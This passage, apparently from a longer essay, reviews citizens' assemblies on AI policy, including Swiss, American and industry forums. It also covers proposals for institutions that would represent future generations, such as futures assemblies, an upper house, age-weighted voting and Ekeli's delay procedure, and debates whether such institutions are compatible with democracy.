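The Swiss assembly had the broadest discussion of AI. The EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that the organisers wrote to 7,000 randomly selected people. Of these, 734 answered a questionnaire and 177 offered to attend for four days. The organisers then chose 40 of the volunteers by weighted lottery to match the population as closely as possible on age, sex, education and politics.

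The 40 members produced 20 proposals, including a federal AI office, long-term funding for research, support for workers who have to change careers, and labels for work made by humans. They also wanted to limit how far AI systems can make decisions on their own. Like Amodei, they thought AI might be developing too fast for politics, and they asked political authorities to act without delay.

These are sensible proposals, and they suggest that ordinary people can discuss AI policy without panicking or dismissing the risks. They don't show that the discussion improved anyone's judgement of catastrophic risk. In the questionnaire, 63% of respondents were very or extremely concerned that AI could become too powerful or uncontrollable, but they answered it before the assembly met. Catastrophe was also not one of the assembly's five main themes.

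Forty people are also a small sample. Even if the lottery had been random, a 60% majority among them could easily correspond to anything from 45% to 75% of the public. Volunteering also biases the sample. People on the far right of the political scale made up 11.2% of those who answered the questionnaire but 6.8% of the volunteers, and the lottery only partly corrected this.

The American poll was better designed to measure what people learn, because the organisers compared participants with 340 people who did not deliberate. But Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* shows that the poll concerned Colorado's law on automated decisions, which deals mainly with discrimination. The poll could test whether people can judge rules for an algorithm that screens tenants, but not whether they can judge the risk of losing control of AI.

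The Industry-Wide Forum came closer to the problem of autonomous systems. According to Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI*, participants favoured AI agents for low-risk tasks and were wary of using them in medicine or finance. After discussion, they became open to these riskier uses with safeguards, such as requiring the user to approve an action before the agent completes it. This distinction is reasonable, and many specialists would make a similar one, but it concerns harm to individual users, which people can picture more easily than a swarm of agents that nobody can shut down.

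Organisers could test this directly by asking a random sample of people how much catastrophic risk they would accept in exchange for faster medical progress, before and after hearing from both worried and sceptical researchers. They would need a comparison group, and they should include factual questions to tell whether participants had learned something or had only changed their minds.

### Who writes the briefing

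Whoever chooses the experts and writes the briefing can influence the result without lying. The companies involved in the Industry-Wide Forum included Meta and Microsoft, which have a commercial interest in selling AI agents. Academics and non-profits, among them the Center for Democracy and Technology, checked the briefing for balance. Such checks help protect against slanted facts, but they help less against a narrow question. A forum on how agents should behave gives participants little chance to say that companies should not build some of them.

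AI-safety groups would face the same suspicion if they paid for an assembly. An organiser could open with the hacking incidents of July 2026 to encourage support for a pause, or with a patient whom AI had helped to diagnose to encourage support for faster development. The choice of moral argument matters too. In a Japanese survey by Toshiaki Hiromitsu, summarised by Tasaki and Kameyama, appeals to avoiding harm and to the survival of the world were more powerful than appeals to equality or to the greatest total well-being.

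Role-play makes this problem worse, because participants need a future to imagine. Kuo and colleagues cite a large survey in which taking a future perspective made people more willing to accept higher water charges, especially if they were pessimistic about the future. Someone who imagines a ruined 2060 will make different demands of people today than someone who imagines a rich one. If the organisers describe that future, they have already made part of the decision, but if they leave it open, each participant may be speaking for a different set of people.

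Organisers could reduce the problem by having supporters and opponents of regulation agree on the briefing and by publishing it. They could also give some groups a hopeful description of 2060 and others a frightening one. A recommendation made under both descriptions would deserve more weight than one made under only one of them.

### What governments do with the advice

Most assemblies can only make recommendations. The Brussels Times' *EU citizens demand tougher safeguards for democracy* reports that the EU panel's 23 recommendations will "inform" the European Commission's work, which commits the Commission to very little. A government can also choose the recommendations it likes and claim public support for them.

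Advice can still have large effects when it leads to a vote. Ireland's assembly, set up in 2016, recommended changing the constitutional ban on abortion. The government then held a referendum, and voters removed the ban. The assembly's members had no mandate, but voters, who did not need one, made the final decision.

Some theorists would give randomly selected citizens a share of legislative power, but supporters of assemblies on AI have mostly asked for less. In 2026 a report from the University of Edinburgh called on the British government to set up a permanent citizens' assembly on AI and society, which would make recommendations. A permanent body could follow up on its own advice, whereas most assemblies disband before the government replies.

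Xiyue (2026), in *What an AI Citizens' Assembly Should—and Should Not—Decide*, proposes dividing the work between citizens and specialists. Citizens would say in advance what society values and how much risk it will accept, and would help set limits on what officials may do in an emergency. Specialists would diagnose technical failures, since that takes expertise, speed and sometimes secrecy. Afterwards, an assembly would review whether officials had stayed within the limits.

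This would suit emergency powers like those in the draft SAFE AI Act. An assembly could recommend, for example, that an order to halt development expire after 60 days unless Congress renews it. But values and facts are harder to separate than Xiyue suggests. Citizens who decide that a one in 1,000 chance of catastrophe is too high still depend on specialists to tell them whether the chance is one in 100 or one in a million, and AI specialists disagree by at least that much.

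## Proposals for binding institutions and the objection that they replace democracy

Elected politicians can ignore a citizens' assembly that only gives advice. Some philosophers have therefore designed institutions with binding powers to block or delay bills, or to change how much each person's vote counts. Critics answer that institutions strong enough to protect the distant future would no longer be democratic.

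### From research bodies to a second chamber

In *Longtermist Institutional Reform*, a 2021 chapter, John and MacAskill recommend a detailed programme of four reforms, of which only the last could stop a law. Tyler John also devised the assembly of under-40s with delayed pension bonuses.

The proposals start with permanent research institutes inside government, which would choose their own topics and publish reports on long-term trends and the likely effects of policy. Professional associations, not politicians, could appoint the researchers. The main precedent is the Office of Technology Assessment, which produced 750 studies for the United States Congress between 1972 and 1995. Congress abolished the office even though 91% of congressional staff in one survey found its reports useful or very useful.

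A futures assembly would be a permanent citizens' assembly with a duty to represent future generations. Its 50 to 250 members, chosen by lottery, would serve full-time for about two years on a legislator's salary and set their own agenda. The government would not have to follow their advice. John and MacAskill think the advice would carry nearly as much authority as a consensus of the whole population. That overstates its authority, because the members would have spent two years hearing evidence that nobody else had heard. Their advice would be better evidence of what a well-informed public might think than of what the actual public thinks.

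Posterity impact assessments would work like the environmental assessments that many countries already require. Legislators who proposed a bill with significant effects beyond the next two to four years would have to research those effects and publish their findings. Lord Bird's bill contained a similar duty. The penalty for a harmful bill could be only embarrassment, but John and MacAskill also suggest making legislators pay an insurance premium to cover the expected damage. This would give an unelected assessor a large power, because whoever calculated the premium could make a bill too expensive to propose.

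The fourth reform would create an upper house of the national legislature devoted entirely to future generations, while the lower house would attend to people alive today. Either house could propose a law, but both would have to pass it. The upper house's members would be eligible voters chosen by lottery, and some places might go to experts, also chosen by lottery. As in John's assembly, members' pensions would depend on how their decisions turned out.

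The house would agree on measurable long-term targets with an independent body, such as a research institute, and members would have to cite those targets when they justified a proposal. *Securing Political Accountability to Future Generations with Retrospective Accountability*, a later paper by John, gives examples of targets for a futures assembly, including economic growth, unemployment, inequality, carbon dioxide levels and even population size. People disagree about most of these, and a house that set its own targets would be settling political arguments without an election.

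Judging the house by later generations' opinions of it is also not fully objective. Baumann (2020), in *Representing future generations in the political process*, imagines a society choosing permanently between a Red and a Blue ideology. Whichever it chooses, its descendants will hold that ideology and approve of the choice. A powerful house could similarly earn its pensions by shaping the opinions of the people who would later award them.

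John and MacAskill call the upper house speculative and say it would need a culture more focused on the long term than that of any modern nation. But they hope that modest reforms will prepare the way for powerful ones, and a legislator might reasonably want to know that before voting for a modest reform such as a research institute.

### Votes weighted by age

MacAskill has also suggested giving younger people's votes more weight, roughly in proportion to how long they can expect to live. In the version quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Age-Weighted Voting?* (2019), votes from people aged 18 to 27 would count six times, and older people's votes would count for less. The same electorate would choose an ordinary parliament, so nobody would need to choose special representatives. MacAskill estimated that the change would lower the median American voter's age from 55 to 40. In *Age-Weighted Voting*,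 MacAskill (2019) said the idea needed much more investigation before he would endorse it.

His case rests partly on fairness. A 20-year-old will live with a decision about public debt for much longer than an 80-year-old will. People who die young also get fewer chances to vote, and giving young people's votes extra weight would partly make up for this. *Should We Increase Young People's Voting Power?* defends a conditional version of the argument, in which anyone who accepts the all-affected principle has reason to accept weighting votes by age.

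If length of life justifies extra votes, though, it is hard to limit the argument to age. Women live longer than men on average, and rich people live longer than poor people, but few democrats would give either group heavier votes. Baumann is sceptical for a related reason. "One person, one vote" is a simple rule everyone can recognise, and a government that starts giving people unequal votes has many opportunities to misuse the power.

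The scheme also gives nothing directly to people not yet born. It helps them only if younger voters care more about the distant future, and the studies John reviewed gave little reason to expect that.

In 2026 the European Economic and Social Committee, an advisory body of the European Union, published a narrower proposal that would keep equal votes in ordinary elections. An independent commission of experts and youth representatives would identify policies with serious long-term risks, such as major new oil extraction, and could call an age-weighted referendum on them. This would limit unequal voting to a few decisions, but the commission would choose which ones.

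### Reserved seats and the power to delay

Other proposals would change the legislature rather than the weight of each vote. The political theorist Andrew Dobson suggested reserving some seats for representatives of future generations, whom environmental groups would elect from among their members. Ekeli (2009) objects in *Constitutional Experiments* that this would give environmentalists two votes and everyone else one. The proposal would also assume that environmentalists know best what future people need, although pensions and public debt will matter to future people too.

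Kristian Skagen Ekeli, a Norwegian philosopher, had already proposed a different version in 2005. Every voter would cast two votes, one for an ordinary representative and one for a representative of future generations. Anyone who cared about later generations could found a party to compete for the second vote. If these representatives had 5% of the seats, a parliament of 300 would include 15 of them. Voters could remove them at the next election, so they would be more accountable than members chosen by lottery. But they would answer only to the living, and a pensioner could use her second vote to support a party that promised higher pensions. Ekeli accepts that this could make the seats ineffective.

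He later turned to a procedure that any large minority of ordinary legislators could use:

1. At least one-third of the legislators (100 members in a parliament of 300) object to a bill and present a plausible case that it could seriously harm future generations.
2. They demand that parliament postpone the bill until after the next election, or that the government hold a referendum on it in one to two years.
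3. Legislators who reject the case can go to a constitutional court. They have to rebut the minority's evidence, and the court can refuse the delay if it finds the case unconvincing.
4. After the election or in the referendum, an ordinary majority makes the final decision.

Ekeli (2016), in *Electoral Design, Sub-Majority Rules, and Representation for Future Generations*, considers how a minority might abuse the procedure to obstruct a bill it simply disliked. He thinks the court could stop many such attempts and voters could punish the rest. He also denies that the procedure is undemocratic, because it gives the minority time and publicity but not the final decision. He admits that the procedure would be useless if more than two-thirds of legislators cared only about the short term.

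Ordinary democracies have had similar rules with no special connection to future generations. Denmark's constitution lets one-third of the members of parliament demand a referendum on most kinds of bill. In 1963 a minority used this power against four land laws, and voters rejected all four. Finland long allowed one-third of its members of parliament to postpone ordinary bills until after an election, but ended this through reforms in the late 1980s and early 1990s.

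The main weakness of Ekeli's procedure is that it can only delay bills. It suits a bill to sell off a national forest, because the forest will still be there after the election. It works much less well against a government that neglects the future by doing nothing, since a minority cannot use it to force a bill through. Opponents could even use it against a bill to restrict dangerous AI systems, by arguing that the bill would deprive later generations of new medicines and asking for a delay of several years. Advocates who already think legislatures are too slow would have little reason to welcome such a delay. John would let courts or a large majority of legislators lift any delay that a futures assembly imposed, and Ekeli's procedure would benefit from a similar exception for urgent bills.

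### Why population cannot decide the shares

None of these schemes gives future people power in proportion to their numbers. With 10<sup>14</sup> expected future people and 8 billion people alive, equal votes for everyone would leave the living with

$$\frac{8 \times 10^{9}}{10^{14} + 8 \times 10^{9}} \approx 0.00008 = 0.008\%$$

of the total. A parliament would need about 12,500 members before the living were entitled to one of them. Whoever claimed to speak for the unborn would win every vote.

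Living people's share would also depend on a guess about how many people will ever exist, and a constitution cannot sensibly rest on such a guess. Schmidt and Barrett report that estimates start at 10<sup>18</sup> if there is a small chance that people settle other star systems or that future minds are digital. Using that number would cut living people's share by a further factor of 10,000.

Every workable scheme therefore fixes the future's share by some other rule:

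| Scheme | Who acts for the future | Power |
|---|---|---|
| Futures assembly | Citizens chosen by lot | Advice only |
| Upper house | Citizens and perhaps experts, chosen by lot | A veto over every law |
| Age-weighted voting | Younger voters | Up to six times the basic weight |
| Ekeli's reserved seats | Members whom all voters elect | About 5% of the seats |
| Ekeli's minority procedure | Any third of the elected legislators | Delay or a referendum |

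Only living people can decide how much of their power to give up, and these rules reflect their judgement. That judgement may be good, but the claim that future people are an excluded majority can't justify it, because a majority would be entitled to more than 5% of the seats.

The number of future people could matter again in the impact assessments. John and MacAskill want assessors not to discount well-being merely because it comes later. Suppose a policy would certainly give each of 10<sup>14</sup> future people a benefit worth one cent. The total would be $1 trillion, enough to outweigh a cost of up to $125 for every person alive. In practice, assessors could hardly be certain of such a benefit. Legislators could also vote against the policy despite a favorable assessment, which is a good reason to keep assessments advisory.

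### Five requirements and a substitution test

In a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, Gregory and Maheshwari argue that institutional longtermism cannot be reconciled with democracy. They have no quarrel with ordinary long-term planning, such as environmental rules or research funding. Their target is the idea of redesigning government around the very distant future, which they think would need five things:

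- **Permanence:** Voters and legislators could not abolish the institutions or cut their funding, because the projects would take decades or centuries.
- **Irreversibility:** Later majorities could not easily overturn important decisions. A constitution might require 90% approval to change them.
- **Expert authority:** Specialists in subjects such as existential risk and population ethics would make binding decisions.
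- **Insulation from voters:** Officials would serve for perhaps 20 years without facing re-election, because people who pay for a programme now may never see its benefits.
- **Priority for future people:** When interests conflicted, those of future people would usually win because there would be so many more of them.

They then carry out what they call the Substitution Test. They replace each of four features of democracy with what longtermism supposedly needs and ask whether the result is still a democracy.

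| Feature of democracy | Replacement | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Officials regularly need a new mandate | Permanent bodies | A Future Generations Council whose members might serve for life |
| Later majorities can change course | Entrenched decisions | A 90% threshold for changing AI-safety rules |
| Officials answer to the people they govern | Officials answer to people who do not yet exist | A board for "future stakeholders" that can overrule a majority |
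| The future stays open to political argument | Experts choose a path and lock it in | A panel of AI-safety experts with binding power over technology policy |

Gregory and Maheshwari compare adding binding institutions to a democracy to replacing the parts of a car. A car with a new engine is still a car, but after enough replacements it becomes something else. Likewise, the country might still hold elections, but voters could no longer change the most important decisions. Gregory and Maheshwari concede that survival might justify this loss of control, but they want longtermists to acknowledge it.

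The test works against a government that made all four substitutions, but it is much less clear that longtermists have to make them. A commenter on the post replied that the five requirements are only what a single-minded longtermist might like. A safety law that a simple majority could repeal would still do some good while it lasted. An animal-welfare campaigner might likewise want a law that 90% of voters could not repeal, but nobody concludes from this that animal welfare is incompatible with democracy. The commenter added that a government could spend a tenth of its resources on the long term and decide everything else as before.

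Gregory and Maheshwari could answer that weak protection often fails. Israel abolished its commissioner, and Congress abolished the Office of Technology Assessment. A longtermist who believes that one lapse could end humanity has reason to want a law that nobody can repeal. John and MacAskill hope to move from modest reforms to powerful ones, so the worry about such a law is more than hypothetical.

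But longtermists also have their own reasons to avoid entrenchment. The people of 2075 are future people too, and they will know things about technology that nobody knows now. A 90% threshold would bind them to the mistakes of 2025. The commenter made this point. Similarly, John wants his futures assembly to last but expects the public to abolish it if its members become corrupt, and he counts on that threat to keep them honest.

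### Schmidt and Barrett's case for reconciliation

Gregory and Maheshwari say their opponents insist that longtermism is "perfectly compatible" with democracy. Schmidt and Barrett's chapter is more cautious. It sets out a research programme and concludes that the conflict between the two is less clear than it looks.

They begin with an argument that seems to make the conflict worse:

1. When enough is at stake, good consequences outweigh other moral considerations, such as consent.
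2. Some choices between institutions could affect trillions of future lives, so an enormous amount is at stake.
3. So consequences should largely decide those choices.

A government that accepted this could override voters whenever it thought the future was in danger. Schmidt and Barrett note that the philosopher John Halstead thinks nearly all major theories of democracy already accept something like the first premise. On his reading, even people who value democracy for its own sake would give it up if the stakes were high enough and another system worked better. People who think that no number of small harms can outweigh one large harm would reject the argument, as would many who see no value in creating additional happy people.

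Schmidt and Barrett's main reply is that democracy has better consequences. Democracies seem to grow faster, protect human rights better and rarely fight each other. They may also be better at noticing mistakes. Longtermists worry that a dictatorship with advanced surveillance could keep itself in power for centuries, or that a society could permanently adopt the wrong values. Elections and free debate make both less likely.

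They also consider whether larger groups decide better. According to the Condorcet Jury Theorem, if each member of a group judges independently and is right more than half the time, a majority is more likely to be right than any one member. If 101 people each have a 55% chance of being right, their majority will be right about 84% of the time. If each has only a 45% chance, the majority will be right about 16% of the time. The argument for larger groups therefore depends on whether ordinary people are competent enough to judge long-term policy. Schmidt and Barrett suggest that perhaps nobody, including experts, is very competent, which would weaken the case for handing power to experts. Gregory and Maheshwari reply that an AI-safety researcher still understands the technical risks better than an average legislator. They are right, but it would be Estlund's expert/boss fallacy to conclude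 that the researcher should therefore decide.

Legitimacy, the right to rule, is harder to reconcile with longtermism. On common theories, a government is legitimate if the governed consent, if it follows a fair democratic procedure, or if it can justify its laws to all reasonable citizens. A longtermist policy that most people reject could fail all three tests. Schmidt and Barrett point out that efforts to prevent extinction might still pass, because extinction would also kill people alive today. They mention the argument that an emergency can make unusual powers legitimate, but doubt that many theorists would accept it. They also warn that a permanent state of emergency should alarm longtermists as much as anyone.

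Another reply is that future people are also among the governed, so a government needs to justify itself to them. The political theorist Ludvig Beckman denies that present governments rule future people, since later generations can repeal the laws they inherit. His argument works only if they can in practice repeal those laws. If a constitution requires 90% approval for a change, the people who wrote it do rule their descendants to some extent, without having asked them. Entrenching a law therefore gives future people a much stronger claim to a say in the decision, because it limits their power to reverse it.

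The two sides partly address different questions. Schmidt and Barrett give longtermists reasons to support democracy. Gregory and Maheshwari show that one set of longtermist institutions would not be democratic. If both are right, longtermists have good reasons not to build those institutions.

### Central banks, constitutional courts and advisers

Democracies already give unelected bodies a great deal of power, so anyone who objects that binding institutions replace democracy has to explain why those existing bodies are acceptable. González-Ricoy contrasts watchdogs, such as commissioners for future generations, with agencies that can make final decisions, such as central banks and constitutional courts.

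Advisory proposals easily pass the Substitution Test because a research institute, a futures assembly or an impact assessment with no insurance premium leaves elections, repeal and accountability as they were. Critics can still object that they waste money or that a narrow group runs them. Smith, in *Democratising Democracy for Future Generations*, complains that most proposals are elitist and assume that the public cannot be trusted with long-term decisions. This criticism applies more to a panel of specialists than to an assembly of ordinary citizens.

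A central bank is a more difficult case, because experts make binding decisions and voters cannot remove them. Governors of the United States Federal Reserve can serve for 14 years, but the president nominates them, the Senate confirms them, and Congress can rewrite the bank's mandate by ordinary law. The European Central Bank is much more entrenched, since its independence rests on treaties that all member states must agree to change. Both banks have a fairly narrow task. González-Ricoy mentions a similar plan for the climate, in which an independent agency would set a carbon tax to meet an emissions target. If parliament set the target and could change it, voters would keep the most important decision.

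Baumann asks why a society that cared about the future would need any of these institutions, and why a society that didn't care would create them. Central banks also help to answer this question. Governments made them independent partly because they expected to be tempted to cut interest rates before elections. A parliament that cares about the future today might likewise want protection against its own behaviour in an election year.

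The United States Supreme Court goes further. Its judges have legal expertise and serve for life, and voters can't remove them. If the court rules that a law violates the constitution, opponents of the ruling need two-thirds of both houses of Congress and 38 states to amend the constitution, or they must wait for the court to overturn the ruling. The court therefore has four of the five features on Gregory and Maheshwari's list, all except priority for future people. Most people still call the United States a democracy, although many of them think the court has too much power.

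Gregory and Maheshwari anticipate this example. They answer that one such body may be tolerable, but that longtermism would need so many that democratic choice would become impossible. This is reasonable, but it changes their argument. They set out to show that longtermism and democracy are incompatible in principle, and now say that a democracy can contain some entrenched expert bodies but not too many. Each proposal therefore has to be examined separately.

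The same applies to constitutional clauses that protect future generations. Courts in the Philippines, Chile and the Netherlands have enforced principles of fairness between generations, according to González-Ricoy. *Institutional Innovations for Future Generations* (Averchenkova, Hickey and colleagues, 2026), a report for the pro-democracy organisation International IDEA, argues that such safeguards can strengthen democracy by preserving choices for later citizens. That is plausible for a clause that protects drinking water, but less so for one that fixes tax rates for a century, because it would leave later citizens with fewer choices.

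### The upper house and irreversible decisions

The objection applies most clearly to the upper house. Suppose both houses pass a law in 2040 that bans a technology. By 2050 most voters think the ban was a mistake and elect a lower house that promises to repeal it. The upper house can block the repeal, and voters cannot remove its members because a lottery chose them. The ban could last as long as the upper house wanted, even without a 90% rule. The upper house would also have a veto over taxes, schools and everything else, whereas a central bank controls only monetary policy.

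John and MacAskill don't say who could abolish the upper house. If the house had to consent to its own abolition, it would be close to permanent. A democracy that wanted to experiment could let the lower house override the upper house after a year, much as the British House of Commons can eventually pass most bills that the Lords reject. It could also make the upper house expire after 20 years unless voters renewed it in a referendum. A determined majority could then still harm future people, as it can in any democracy.

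Gregory and Maheshwari's own principles support more protection against irreversible decisions. They value democracy partly because later majorities can change course, but a majority can take away that ability by doing something that nobody can undo, such as letting a species die out or burying waste that will poison a river. A power to delay such decisions protects the choices of later voters, unlike a power to block repeal, which restricts them. Ekeli's procedure would fit this purpose if it covered only bills with irreversible effects, and if a court or a large majority could lift the delay in an emergency.

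The court would then have to decide which effects were irreversible, and that would often be difficult. In the debate over pausing AI, for example, each side can argue that the other's policy might do irreversible harm.
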